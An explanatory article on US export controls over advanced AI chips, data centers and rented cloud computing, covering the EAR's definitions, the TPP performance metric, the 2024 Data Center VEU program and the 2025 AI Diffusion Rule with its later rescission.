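# Export controls on AI computing: chips, data centers and cloud services

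## How export law treats AI chips, servers and rented computing

Export controls on AI computing are government rules on who abroad may buy the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, who may rent time on those chips, and what a foreign data center must do before receiving them. The United States has by far the most elaborate rules. It has leverage because Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the advanced chips, and the factories in Taiwan that make them depend on American software and machinery. Buyers install the chips in servers, which are housed in data centers, often by the thousand. A company can own a data center or pay a cloud provider to use its chips over a network. Renting has proved much harder to regulate than selling because export law was developed for goods that cross borders, and a rented chip stays where it is.

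The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on civilian technology and "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department controls weapons exports and the Treasury administers sanctions, so a single sale may have to comply with more than one agency's rules.

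### Exports, licenses and what a seller knows

*Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part of BIS's export rules, defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end user or end use within one foreign country.

If a Texas firm sells a rack of servers to a data center in Malaysia, the sale is an export. If the buyer later ships the rack to Thailand, that is a reexport, and if it sells the rack to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. A company also makes an in-country transfer if it keeps its servers but changes their end use, a detail of wording that became important in 2026. BIS treats goods routed through a third country as exports to their final destination.

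The definitions also cover some intangible transfers. Showing controlled technology (such as design data) or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. The definitions contain no similar rule for letting a foreigner run a program on a computer that stays where it is.

An item is "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations) when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it. This covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and certain foreign-made goods. BIS notes that a seller of such an item needs a license only if another part of the rules requires one because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what the recipient will do with it.

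The Commerce Control List classifies items under entries, each with its own code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. Paragraphs ending in ".z" cover products that other entries list for other reasons, such as their encryption, but that are also powerful enough to belong with the AI chips. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are called EAR99, and most of them ship freely.

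A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the applicant has described, and BIS can attach conditions to it. BIS announces its policy for reviewing applications in advance. Applicants can expect approval under a presumption of approval and denial under a presumption of denial, while the outcome of case-by-case review is open. A change in review policy can matter as much as a change in what the law covers. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

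A license exception is a standing permission in the rules that lets a seller who meets its terms ship without applying for a license. Some exceptions require advance notice to the agency, but BIS (2024), for example, allowed certain transactions in advanced computing items under License Exception ACA without any notification. A common set of restrictions applies to every exception and bars its use for countries under embargo or sanctions. Sellers can also rely on advance approval of the buyer, which a 2024 program opened to foreign data centers.

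Many of these requirements, especially those on end uses and end users, depend on what the seller knows. The EAR define "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does. The definition, as BIS restated it in a 2004 proposed rule, covers positive knowledge of a circumstance and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded or willfully avoided known facts. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog on corporate compliance, the high-probability wording entered the EAR in 1996 and matches the test that American anti-bribery law has used since 1988. In both, the wording is meant to cover willful blindness, such as when an executive deliberately avoids asking questions.

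In practice, the standard requires a seller to pay attention to the facts available to it. BIS tells companies to check whether a deal shows "red flags", abnormal circumstances which suggest that the goods may be going to the wrong use, user or place. A hypothetical but realistic example is a trading company with no data center that orders two thousand AI chips for delivery to a freight forwarder. A seller that ships anyway and later learns that the chips went to a forbidden buyer will struggle to show that it lacked knowledge.

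### Chips made in Taiwan

An Nvidia chip can be made in Taiwan, installed in a server at a nearby plant and shipped to Singapore without entering the United States. BIS still claims jurisdiction over it under its advanced computing foreign direct product rule. A "direct product" is, roughly, the immediate result of using a given technology or piece of software. The rule applies to foreign-made chips and computers that fall under 3A090, 4A090 or the related .z paragraphs, and there are two ways to establish a connection to the United States.

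Under one test, a chip is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR and appears in a long list of control entries. Under the other, a chip is subject to the EAR if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is a direct product of listed American technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single essential testing machine made with listed American technology or software can bring the plant's advanced chips under American jurisdiction. Hardly any factory can make advanced chips without American tools, so in practice nearly all such chips are subject to the EAR.

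The direct product rule now applies to destinations in "any location worldwide", whereas in 2023 it applied only to a list of country groups. In November 2026 BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that it had never enforced, but it kept the direct product rule's worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. That scope determines whether a chip is subject to the EAR, not whether it needs a license. A chip that goes from Taiwan to a German company's data center in Germany is subject to the EAR but ordinarily needs no license, while the same chip bound for Shanghai needs one.

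An older rule also covers foreign-made goods based on their American content. For most destinations, a foreign-made product comes under the EAR when controlled American components make up more than 25 percent of its value. For a handful of embargoed countries, the threshold is 10 percent. The direct product rule matters more for AI servers because it depends on how the chip was made, regardless of the American share of the price.

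### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued the first controls aimed at AI chips on October 7, 2022. They created entries 3A090 and 4A090 and restricted supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China. In October 2023, BIS (2023) revised the controls and restated its reasons for them. It said that advanced chips and supercomputers help a state develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of all of these. It also said that the Chinese government wants the chips for such models so that it can surpass the American military. This reasoning covers the training of AI models in general, even on chips that never enter a weapons laboratory. The revision took effect on November 17, 2023. It rewrote the test for which chips are powerful enough to control, extended the license requirement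 to many more countries, and added a test of where the buyer has its headquarters.

The rewritten test relies on a unit called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip handles; 16 bits is a common choice for training AI models. The same formula appears in a technical note to entry 3A090 as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Chip makers count each step as two operations, so the figure on a datasheet already includes the factor of 2 and only needs to be multiplied by the bit length.

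Nvidia rates the H100, a chip that many AI companies bought in 2023 and 2024, at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 989 times 16, or about 15,800. The October 2023 rule placed any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more in its strictest paragraph, 3A090.a, and the H100 has more than three times that.

Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero, but TPP uses only the "dense" rate. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from appearing weaker just because its maker quotes its speed at a different precision. The H100 runs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but the bit length is half, so its TPP is nearly the same. If TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts.

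TPP can also be added across chips, and BIS tells license applicants to calculate a shipment's aggregate TPP by summing the TPP of every chip in it. A server with eight H100s comes to about 127,000, and a data hall with a thousand H100s comes to about 15.8 million. This makes it possible to write a rule about the size of a whole data center. TPP measures only peak arithmetic, but real workloads also depend on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. BIS acknowledged this in its January 2026 policy on sales to China, which, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, sets a ceiling of 21,000 TPP and a separate ceiling on memory bandwidth.

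### Destinations and headquarters

The EAR sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country can belong to several. Group D:5, which matters most here, covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For this purpose China includes Hong Kong, and the chip rules name Macau separately. Groups D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise other security or weapons concerns, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are both in D:4. Groups A:5 and A:6 are mostly allies and partners.

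In its October 2023 revision, BIS required a license to send the most advanced chips to any country in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. Applications for Macau or a D:5 country, such as China, faced a presumption of denial. Applications for the other countries, including those from Gulf buyers, had a presumption of approval. But a list of destinations alone would let a Chinese company avoid the license requirement by incorporating a subsidiary in a country outside these groups and having the chips delivered there.

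BIS addresses this with a headquarters test. A license is required whenever the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, regardless of where the chips are. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore treated like its parent, and the presumption of approval does not apply to it.

The test has applied since November 17, 2023, but its legal basis was unclear for a while. As Holland & Knight (2026) recount, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement from one section of the EAR to another. When BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS replied on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that a license was still required even for entities located outside D:5 and Macau. The requirement covers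 items in paragraphs .a and .b of entries 3A090 and 4A090, plus the related .z items.

The test applies to the company that receives the chips. A Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia passes, even if all its customers are Chinese.

### Renting instead of buying

A government that wants to keep computing power from someone can control the hardware, the data center or the service, and each requires a different kind of law. To control the hardware, it requires a license to export a chip, depending on where the chip is going and who will own it. To control the data center, it uses an end-use control, which requires a license because of what the recipient will do with the chips, even if they could otherwise be exported without one. BIS did this in 2022 for supercomputers in China. To control the service, it regulates the rental contract, so the provider needs permission to take on the customer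 whether or not anything is shipped.

American sanctions law, which the Treasury administers, does extend to services. The EAR mostly does not, and two letters explain why.

In an advisory opinion of January 13, BIS (2009) answered an October 2008 inquiry about companies that let customers run programs on distant computers over the internet. It said that the service of providing computational capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the customer sent the results of a calculation abroad, the provider was not the exporter of those results either. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality, whereas a seller of hardware must watch for red flags at every sale.

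The opinion had limits. A provider that sent the customer software or technical manuals that were not publicly available might still be exporting them. American persons also remained under a separate prohibition on helping with certain weapons programs, which at that time meant missiles in D:4 countries and chemical or biological weapons anywhere. That prohibition applies to services as well as goods, but only where the provider knows that its service will directly assist the program. The EAR's current list of covered activities also includes some military-intelligence uses, but not the training of commercial AI models.

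The last limit concerned computers exported under a license exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them, even remotely. BIS held that this restriction still applied to such a computer even though the cloud service it supported was outside the EAR. But BIS did not apply the restriction where a cloud spread work over many machines and nobody could tell which user had reached which computer.

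Five years later, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addressed online stores whose customers use a program on the store's server without downloading it. Following its earlier reasoning, BIS concluded that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back while the program stays where it was. This second letter did not rule on renting chips, but it confirmed the reasoning on which renting depended. The definition of "export" in that year's regulations (BIS, 2014) covered shipping or transmitting items and releasing technology or software, and a customer who rents a processor for an hour receives no item, technology or software. In a December 2014 commentary, the lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014) counted three BIS opinions on the subject and concluded that they completed BIS's explanation of how a provider could sell cloud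 computing and storage across borders without needing export authorization.

Nobody in 2009 or 2014 was renting out halls of AI chips. Once companies were, the law let some customers rent chips that they would have needed a license to buy. The Malaysian data center described earlier had a thousand H100s and one large customer, an AI developer in Shanghai. Under the 2023 rules, shipping the chips there needed no license, because Malaysia was outside the D groups and the data center's Malaysian owner passed the headquarters test. BIS did not consider the rental, in which only data crossed a border, to be an export. To buy the same chips lawfully, the Shanghai company would have needed a license that BIS was presumed to refuse. The law firm Wiley wrote in its November 2026 client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, that until that month American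 export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a license.

How far these opinions reach is disputed. An advisory opinion answers one inquirer on the facts given, and the 2009 letter ends with a warning that different facts could bring different obligations. The provider in that letter could not see what its customers ran and often could not tell which machine they ran it on. A company that leases a fixed block of chips to one customer for a year is in a different position. But the main holding relied on the absence of any shipment, not on the provider's ignorance, and nothing ships in a year-long lease either. When BIS narrowed the carve-out in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it also made assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments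 that had served Chinese customers remotely. Morrison Foerster calls those assertions significant but contestable. Judging by the text of the two opinions, the firm's doubt looks justified for the service. It is less clearly justified for the hardware, because conditions can still apply to hardware after it has shipped.

Critics have raised economic objections since the controls began. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace those of American suppliers. Another commenter expected companies that could not follow the rules to "over-comply" and turn away lawful business. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that the United States imposes alone, and that it meant to keep them as focused as its security aims allowed. In November 2026, BIS (2026) still wanted both to stop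 companies from getting around the chip rules through data centers in third countries and to have the world adopt American technology.

Supporters of the controls argue that foreign data centers become more secure when they must meet American standards to receive American chips, and that without such conditions the chips would end up serving the users the rules are meant to exclude. Opponents argue that the conditions add little protection and push foreign customers toward other suppliers, so American companies lose markets and the United States loses influence over how those customers build their data centers.

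## The 2024 program for approved foreign data centers

On October 2, 2024, BIS created a way for foreign data centers to receive controlled chips without a license for each order. It extended an existing program called Validated End User (VEU) authorization, in which BIS approves a foreign buyer in advance and exporters may then ship it the agreed goods. The program had covered only China and India, and most of its users were in the chip industry, such as Samsung and SK hynix, which make memory chips in China. BIS renamed the older program General VEU and called the new one Data Center VEU.

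In the rule's preamble, BIS said it had concluded that some countries subject to a license requirement had "highly trusted environments" where the chips could safely go (Federal Register, 2024). An approved data center would get its hardware faster and more predictably, and BIS would learn who ran the center, who used it and how the operator secured it. BIS expected ten applications under the rule.

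### Who could apply and what approval covered

A data center qualified if it was in a country where 3A090 and 4A090 items needed a license, unless that country was in Group D:5. Based on the country lists that Trade Compliance Resource Hub published in January 2025, the qualifying countries were mainly the Gulf states, much of Central Asia and some others, such as Egypt and Vietnam. A Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia did not need the program in 2024 because it needed no license. An eligible data center could apply itself, or a company that wanted to sell to it could apply on its behalf.

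BIS already presumed that it would approve ordinary license applications from these countries, so the program mostly saved time and reduced uncertainty. These benefits grew in January 2025, when BIS began requiring a purchase order with every license application for AI chips and generally limited the licenses to one year.

An approved data center could receive chips and any other item on the Commerce Control List that needed a license for that country and was "necessary for a data center", such as servers, network switches and encryption equipment. BIS excluded military items in the list's "600 series" and anything it controls for missile-technology or crime-control reasons. The data center had to use the goods at its own facility, though it could move them to another of its approved sites in the same country. It needed separate permission to send them abroad or transfer them to another company.

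### What an applicant had to disclose

BIS asked every VEU applicant for information about its ownership, subsidiaries, joint ventures and dealings with governments or militaries. It also asked for a list of the items the applicant wanted, with each item's export control classification, technical specifications, intended use and the address where it would be located. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement accepting the program's rules, including inspections by American officials.

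Data centers had to add a good deal more:

- a justification for each controlled item
- current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented disclosure
- any business with organizations on BIS's Entity List (foreign parties that face special license requirements) or its list of military end users
- physical and electronic security at each site, and the rules for employees' access
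- plans for cybersecurity, logging, staff security and incident response
- an estimate of how much computing power each end use would need
- the network's design and its service providers
- for a cloud provider, how it identified its tenants and controlled their access
- supply-chain controls and export-compliance training

The preamble and the binding text differ on supply chains and cybersecurity. In the preamble, BIS referred to excluding "prohibited" technology and vendors. In the binding text, it asked for a plan to exclude all equipment of Chinese origin and ensure that "no PRC vendors are in the supply chain" (PRC is the People's Republic of China). Few data centers could promise that, because China makes so many of the cables, power supplies and circuit boards they use. The binding text was looser on cybersecurity, where BIS asked only for a plan. In the preamble, it had mentioned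 compliance with "relevant NIST standards" (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology).

### Review, conditions and reports

The End-User Review Committee decided on applications. According to BIS, Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and other agencies as needed. The committee weighed the applicant's compliance record, its foreign relationships, its ability to prevent misuse and diversion of computing power, and the host country's export controls. BIS added in the preamble that the applicant's national government would "need to engage" Commerce and State to give assurances about safe and secure use of the technology, so a company that had met all its own requirements could still have to wait for its government.

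A successful applicant received a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions. BIS said the conditions might include physical and electronic security measures, on-site reviews, a ban on access for people working for "countries of concern", and a ban on supplying such countries with "computing power above prohibited thresholds". Renting out computing power was not an export, but BIS could still limit it as a condition of receiving chips. BIS did not say what the thresholds were.

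Before the first shipment, the exporter had to obtain the data center's written certification about end use and compliance. The data center then had to report to BIS twice a year, by January 15 and July 15. Each report had to include its inventory, when each item arrived and who received it, how it was using its computing power, and a list of current customers and what each was doing. BIS could also inspect the records on site, and it could change, suspend or revoke an approval at any time. A refused applicant could still apply for ordinary licenses.

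Conditions attached to particular items lapsed if those items stopped needing a license for the destination country. A later government that relaxed the controls would therefore also release data centers from their security commitments.

### Universal and national users

BIS rewrote the program 15 weeks later in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided approved data-center companies into "universal" and "national" validated end users. A universal user or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. National status was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries.

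| | Universal user | National user |
|---|---|---|
| Where it could build | Anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries | One country per authorization |
| Limit on chips | 25% of the company's AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and 7% in any one such country; American companies had to keep at least half at home | 633 million TPP per country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 |
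| Review | 30 days for a complete application, "as appropriate" | No stated period |
| Extra conditions | None at approval | Possible, depending on the country |
| Customer list | Not required | In the application and in each report |
| Agreement with the host government | Not needed for approval | Needed |

The company limits for national users were separate from the rule's limits on whole countries. The table simplifies the requirement for a government agreement. In one place BIS wrote that it "may" seek assurances before approving a national user, but in another it made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. Either government could end the arrangement, and BIS could then withdraw the company's status.

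BIS weakened some disclosure rules. Approved users' twice-yearly reports no longer had to describe how they were using their computing power, and universal users did not have to name any customers. BIS also replaced its blanket demand for a supply chain free of Chinese vendors with a narrower rule that an operator could plausibly meet. The new rule mainly covered advanced chips and networking gear from companies based in Macau or D:5 countries, plus equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission lists as a security risk.

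### FedRAMP High

In January 2025, BIS made the security requirements much more specific by listing standards for applicants to meet. In 2024 it had asked them to describe their security. The most demanding standard was FedRAMP High, which BIS had not named in October 2024.

The US government uses FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, to vet cloud services for its agencies. The High level is for services that hold data, such as law-enforcement or emergency-services records, whose loss or alteration could cause severe or catastrophic harm. It requires roughly 400 controls from NIST 800-53, a catalog of security measures. An operator has to require more than a password for logins, encrypt data with approved software, keep detailed activity logs, scan its systems for weaknesses every month and rehearse disaster recovery. It must also document all of this well enough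 for an outsider to test it.

BIS required data centers to follow NIST 800-53 in a manner "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High". Each year, a foreign operator needed an attestation from an independent assessor that was accredited by FedRAMP and had already taken a cloud provider through High certification. The operator did not have to sell to the US government or obtain a FedRAMP authorization.

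BIS also added nine controls from the catalog, including break-in tests of the building, round-the-clock guards at entrances, a security operations center and security rules for contractors' staff. Operators had until January 15, 2026, to comply with this part of the list and with the parts on AI-specific cybersecurity and staff screening.

### The other security requirements

BIS borrowed three sections of the Defense Department's construction criteria for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. It allowed no windows in the core server areas and required either guards patrolling at all hours or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators also needed a way to detect tampering with hardware and software, and procedures to prevent anyone, presumably including the host government, from seizing the chips.

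For networks and software, operators had to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems and keep usage logs. The strictest rules protected the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Operators had to store the weights on devices that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those devices. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

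That bar was low. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a leak of 63 kilobytes a second would carry them all out in six months (about 15.8 million seconds). A chatbot that sends each user 400 bytes of text a second reaches that rate with about 160 simultaneous users. In practice, nearly every commercial service would have needed the narrow interface.

Operators had to screen everyone with access to the data center or its systems. They had to check people with unescorted access against US sanctions lists. They had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of Macau or a D:5 country, or for a company on the Entity List. Someone who had worked for any other company based in one of those places, such as a former Alibaba engineer, needed additional vetting. Operators also had to run an insider-threat program.

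The supply-chain rules required the operator and the chip supplier to agree on a plan for secure shipping, with an unbroken record of who held the chips. The operator also had to inspect the chips on arrival, report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days, and dispose of old chips in a way that others could verify.

BIS also examined the company behind the data center. An approved user, its parents and its subsidiaries could not have ties, including joint research, to the military or intelligence organizations that BIS restricts. They also had to report investments and loans from companies based in Macau or D:5 countries, with an exception for small holdings in some listed companies.

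The program placed only limited restrictions on customers and remote access. The operator had to carry out due diligence on its users and make sure that the chips did not support Chinese military or intelligence bodies, human rights abuses or other end uses that the EAR prohibit. It could not transfer chips to a company based in China. It also could not train the most powerful class of closed models, roughly those needing 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, in a non-allied country for anyone, including itself. But BIS stated that renting chips for inference, which means running a finished model, was "not prohibited". BIS said it would change this only if it restricted data centers inside the United States in the same way.

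If the company that rents chips in Malaysia to the Shanghai developer had been a national user, the developer could not have used them to train a model of the largest class, but it could have run one or trained a smaller one. The conditions BIS had floated in October 2024 could instead have limited the total computing power that such a customer received, so the longer list of conditions was not clearly stricter on remote access.

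### Twenty thousand chips for Kazakhstan

Suppose a company in Almaty wanted 20,000 Nvidia H100s for a new data center in early 2025. Kazakhstan is neither one of the 18 allies nor a D:5 country, so the company could have sought national status. Its order would have come to 20,000 × 15,800, or about 316 million TPP, half of the 633 million allowed in the first quarter. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 20,000 of them would have come to about 720 million, which was over the limit until it rose in April.

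The Almaty company owned the chips, rented the hall from a local landlord who supplied the guards, and hired a Singaporean firm to run the servers. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) clarified that the owner of the computing hardware applies, not the owner of the building, so the company filed the application and named the other two. The landlord had to vouch in writing for the guards and the building. The Singaporean operator needed its own national authorization for Kazakhstan, because BIS required one whenever owner and operator differed, and Singapore was not on the allied list.

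The application contained the customer list, the security plans and an explanation of how the company could prove that the chips had stayed in Kazakhstan. BIS suggested measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a machine whose reply arrives within two milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, is at most about 200 kilometers away. The method works only if the operator can also show that the reply came from the chip itself.

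Meanwhile, the Kazakh government negotiated its arrangement with the US government. Once the committee agreed, BIS sent its approval letter and added the company to the published list of validated end users. The server maker collected the company's certification and shipped the racks under the agreed security plan.

If the racks arrived in September 2025, the company's first report, listing its inventory, delivery dates and customers, was due on January 15, 2026. The FedRAMP High deadline was the same day. A separate count of chips at each facility was due on February 1, because BIS had written two reporting schedules into the rule. The company had four filings due each year, plus the assessor's annual attestation.

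### Approvals and legal status

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it had begun to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply two days later, and the FedRAMP deadline was still eight months away.

There seems to be no public record of BIS approving a data center under either version of the program. BIS changed the original program after 15 weeks and disowned the changes four months later, which left little time to negotiate an agreement between governments. The lack of recorded approvals is therefore weak evidence about whether operators could have met the standards, but it also means there is no track record for judging whether the program's conditions make data centers more secure.

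The program's current legal status is uncertain. It began in a separate rule three months before the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS did not necessarily end it by rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The most specific account comes from an investment newsletter. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) reports that BIS removed "the Data Center VEU framework" from the section of the EAR that contained it. Taken literally, this means BIS abolished the whole program. But in the same article, Gayed also describes BIS as removing the program's "caps", which would fit a repeal of the 2025 changes alone.

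On either reading, the universal and national categories are gone, and very probably the FedRAMP High requirement too, since BIS introduced all three in January 2025. If the October 2024 version survived, it now covers more countries than it did at first. It applies wherever AI chips need a license outside D:5, and the November rule extended the license requirement to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

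## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and the draft withdrawn in 2026

Besides creating the universal and national categories, the AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send the most advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for small orders and for buyers BIS trusted. BIS released the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. Early in 2026 the Trump administration drafted its own worldwide licensing scheme and withdrew it within weeks. Because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule or issued the 2026 scheme, only their designs and the reactions to them can be examined.

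### Three groups of countries

The most favored group consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Ten were EU members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it chose places whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests.

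A company in one of these countries could receive chips without a license if it and its ultimate parent both had their headquarters in the group and the company signed a one-time certificate. The company promised in the certificate not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group or rent them to outsiders for training the largest models. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

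BIS left its existing restrictions on Macau and the D:5 countries in place. Every other country fell into a middle group, which included Switzerland, Israel, Poland, India and Kazakhstan. The limits affected 120 countries, including China and 17 EU members, according to the European Parliament briefing *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, contrasts these limits with earlier controls, which it describes as "a simple line drawn around China" and a few other countries.

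### How many chips a buyer could get

In the middle group, a buyer's options depended mainly on how many chips it wanted. For small orders BIS created an exception called Low Processing Performance, which let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license. With a TPP of about 15,800 for one H100, that comes to:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s

The allowance covered everything a buyer received under the exception that year, from all suppliers combined. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and the exporter had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). Because BIS set the limit in TPP, newer chips used it up faster, and a buyer could get only about 750 of Nvidia's B200s.

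A buyer that wanted more could apply for an ordinary license. BIS would review applications under a presumption of approval until the country's total reached 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, and after that its policy was to refuse them. This allocation was the total for 2025 through 2027. BIS could raise it by up to 100 percent, to about 100,000 H100s, if the country's government gave assurances about protecting the chips. The Almaty company from the previous section could have applied for a license for its 20,000 H100s, but its order would have used 40 percent of Kazakhstan's three-year allocation.

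The separate limits for national validated end users were much larger. They rose from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s per company in each country at the start of 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS said it set these limits to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters that the most advanced models would need. Several national users could operate in the same country, so BIS put no fixed ceiling on a country's total computing power, only on what the country could obtain without its companies accepting the security requirements.

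Universal users faced limits on shares of their total computing power, not fixed quantities. For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 outside the United States and the 18 allies, but no more than 70,000 in any one of those other countries. If it already had 70,000 in India, it could add 7,000 there only if its total grew by 100,000. An American company at these limits could therefore expand in those countries only as fast as it expanded at home and in allied countries.

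### The control on model weights

BIS also restricted the export of AI model weights for the first time, under a new entry, 4E091. It covered models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations whose developers had not published the weights. Exporters needed a license to send such weights to any country, and BIS applied a presumption of denial to destinations outside the allied group. BIS justified this by how easily weights can be copied, which means that a single leaked copy, unlike a stolen chip, can be duplicated without limit.

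The main exception was for companies headquartered in the allied group, which could store their weights anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries if the facility met part of the security list. An American developer could therefore keep a model in Switzerland, but a Swiss developer would have needed a license to move a comparable model to a data center in Poland. BIS claimed jurisdiction over the Swiss model by treating the servers that trained it as a kind of factory, whose product was subject to the EAR if the servers contained controlled chips.

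BIS exempted published weights and let developers do a limited amount of further training on a published model without the result becoming controlled. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open models improved. BIS placed no new restrictions on access through apps or APIs, so customers anywhere could still use a controlled model that way.

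The chip limits can also be measured against the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. If an H100 runs at 40 percent of its rated speed in training, a buyer with 1,700 of them would need almost five years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A single cluster of 50,000 would need about two months. The small-order exception was too small for training the largest models, as BIS intended. The country allocation was large enough, at least by the standard of early 2025, and BIS was relying on the leading developers to keep moving to bigger clusters.

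### The case for worldwide licensing

BIS first addressed diversion, citing public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was otherwise needed. The headquarters test already required a license for such sales, but it did little if the seller did not find out who owned the buyer. Under a worldwide license requirement, BIS would examine large orders from outside the allied group before the chips shipped.

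BIS's second concern was where the largest clusters were located. It argued that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, always raises the risk of theft, even when the recipient is an ally. If the largest clusters were in the United States and allied countries, the most capable models would be trained there first, and governments would have time to study the dangers of each generation before the means to build it spread. But BIS accepted that American developers needed data centers abroad to serve foreign customers well, and that much of AI's benefit would be lost if other countries could not get chips.

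The chip limits were meant to reconcile these aims. BIS wrote that the country allocations would encourage companies to qualify as validated end users. The incentive was strong, because by 2027 one approved company could have more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary license holders in its country combined. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set "the export and security terms" for the market in the most powerful AI systems.

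The White House made a more commercial argument in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'*, saying that the technology must not move offshore and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The AI developer Anthropic also supported the framework, arguing in a written submission that American dominance in AI depended on keeping an advantage in computing power. It said the framework would keep powerful AI infrastructure out of China's reach while letting the United States set standards.

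### What the American companies objected to

In a statement on the day of the release, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that would do nothing for American security. He complained that it would control technology already found in gaming PCs. BIS had a good answer to that complaint, because it had extended License Exception ACA, which covers powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, to every country except Macau and the D:5 group. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 5,300, is over the control threshold but could still have been sold without a license in Poland or India.

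Finkle's claim that officials had drafted the rule in secret was better supported. The consultations BIS described in the rule's preamble were with other parts of the government. BIS invited public comments and said it had delayed compliance partly so that companies could study the rule and respond. But comments were due on May 15, 2025, the same day companies had to start complying.

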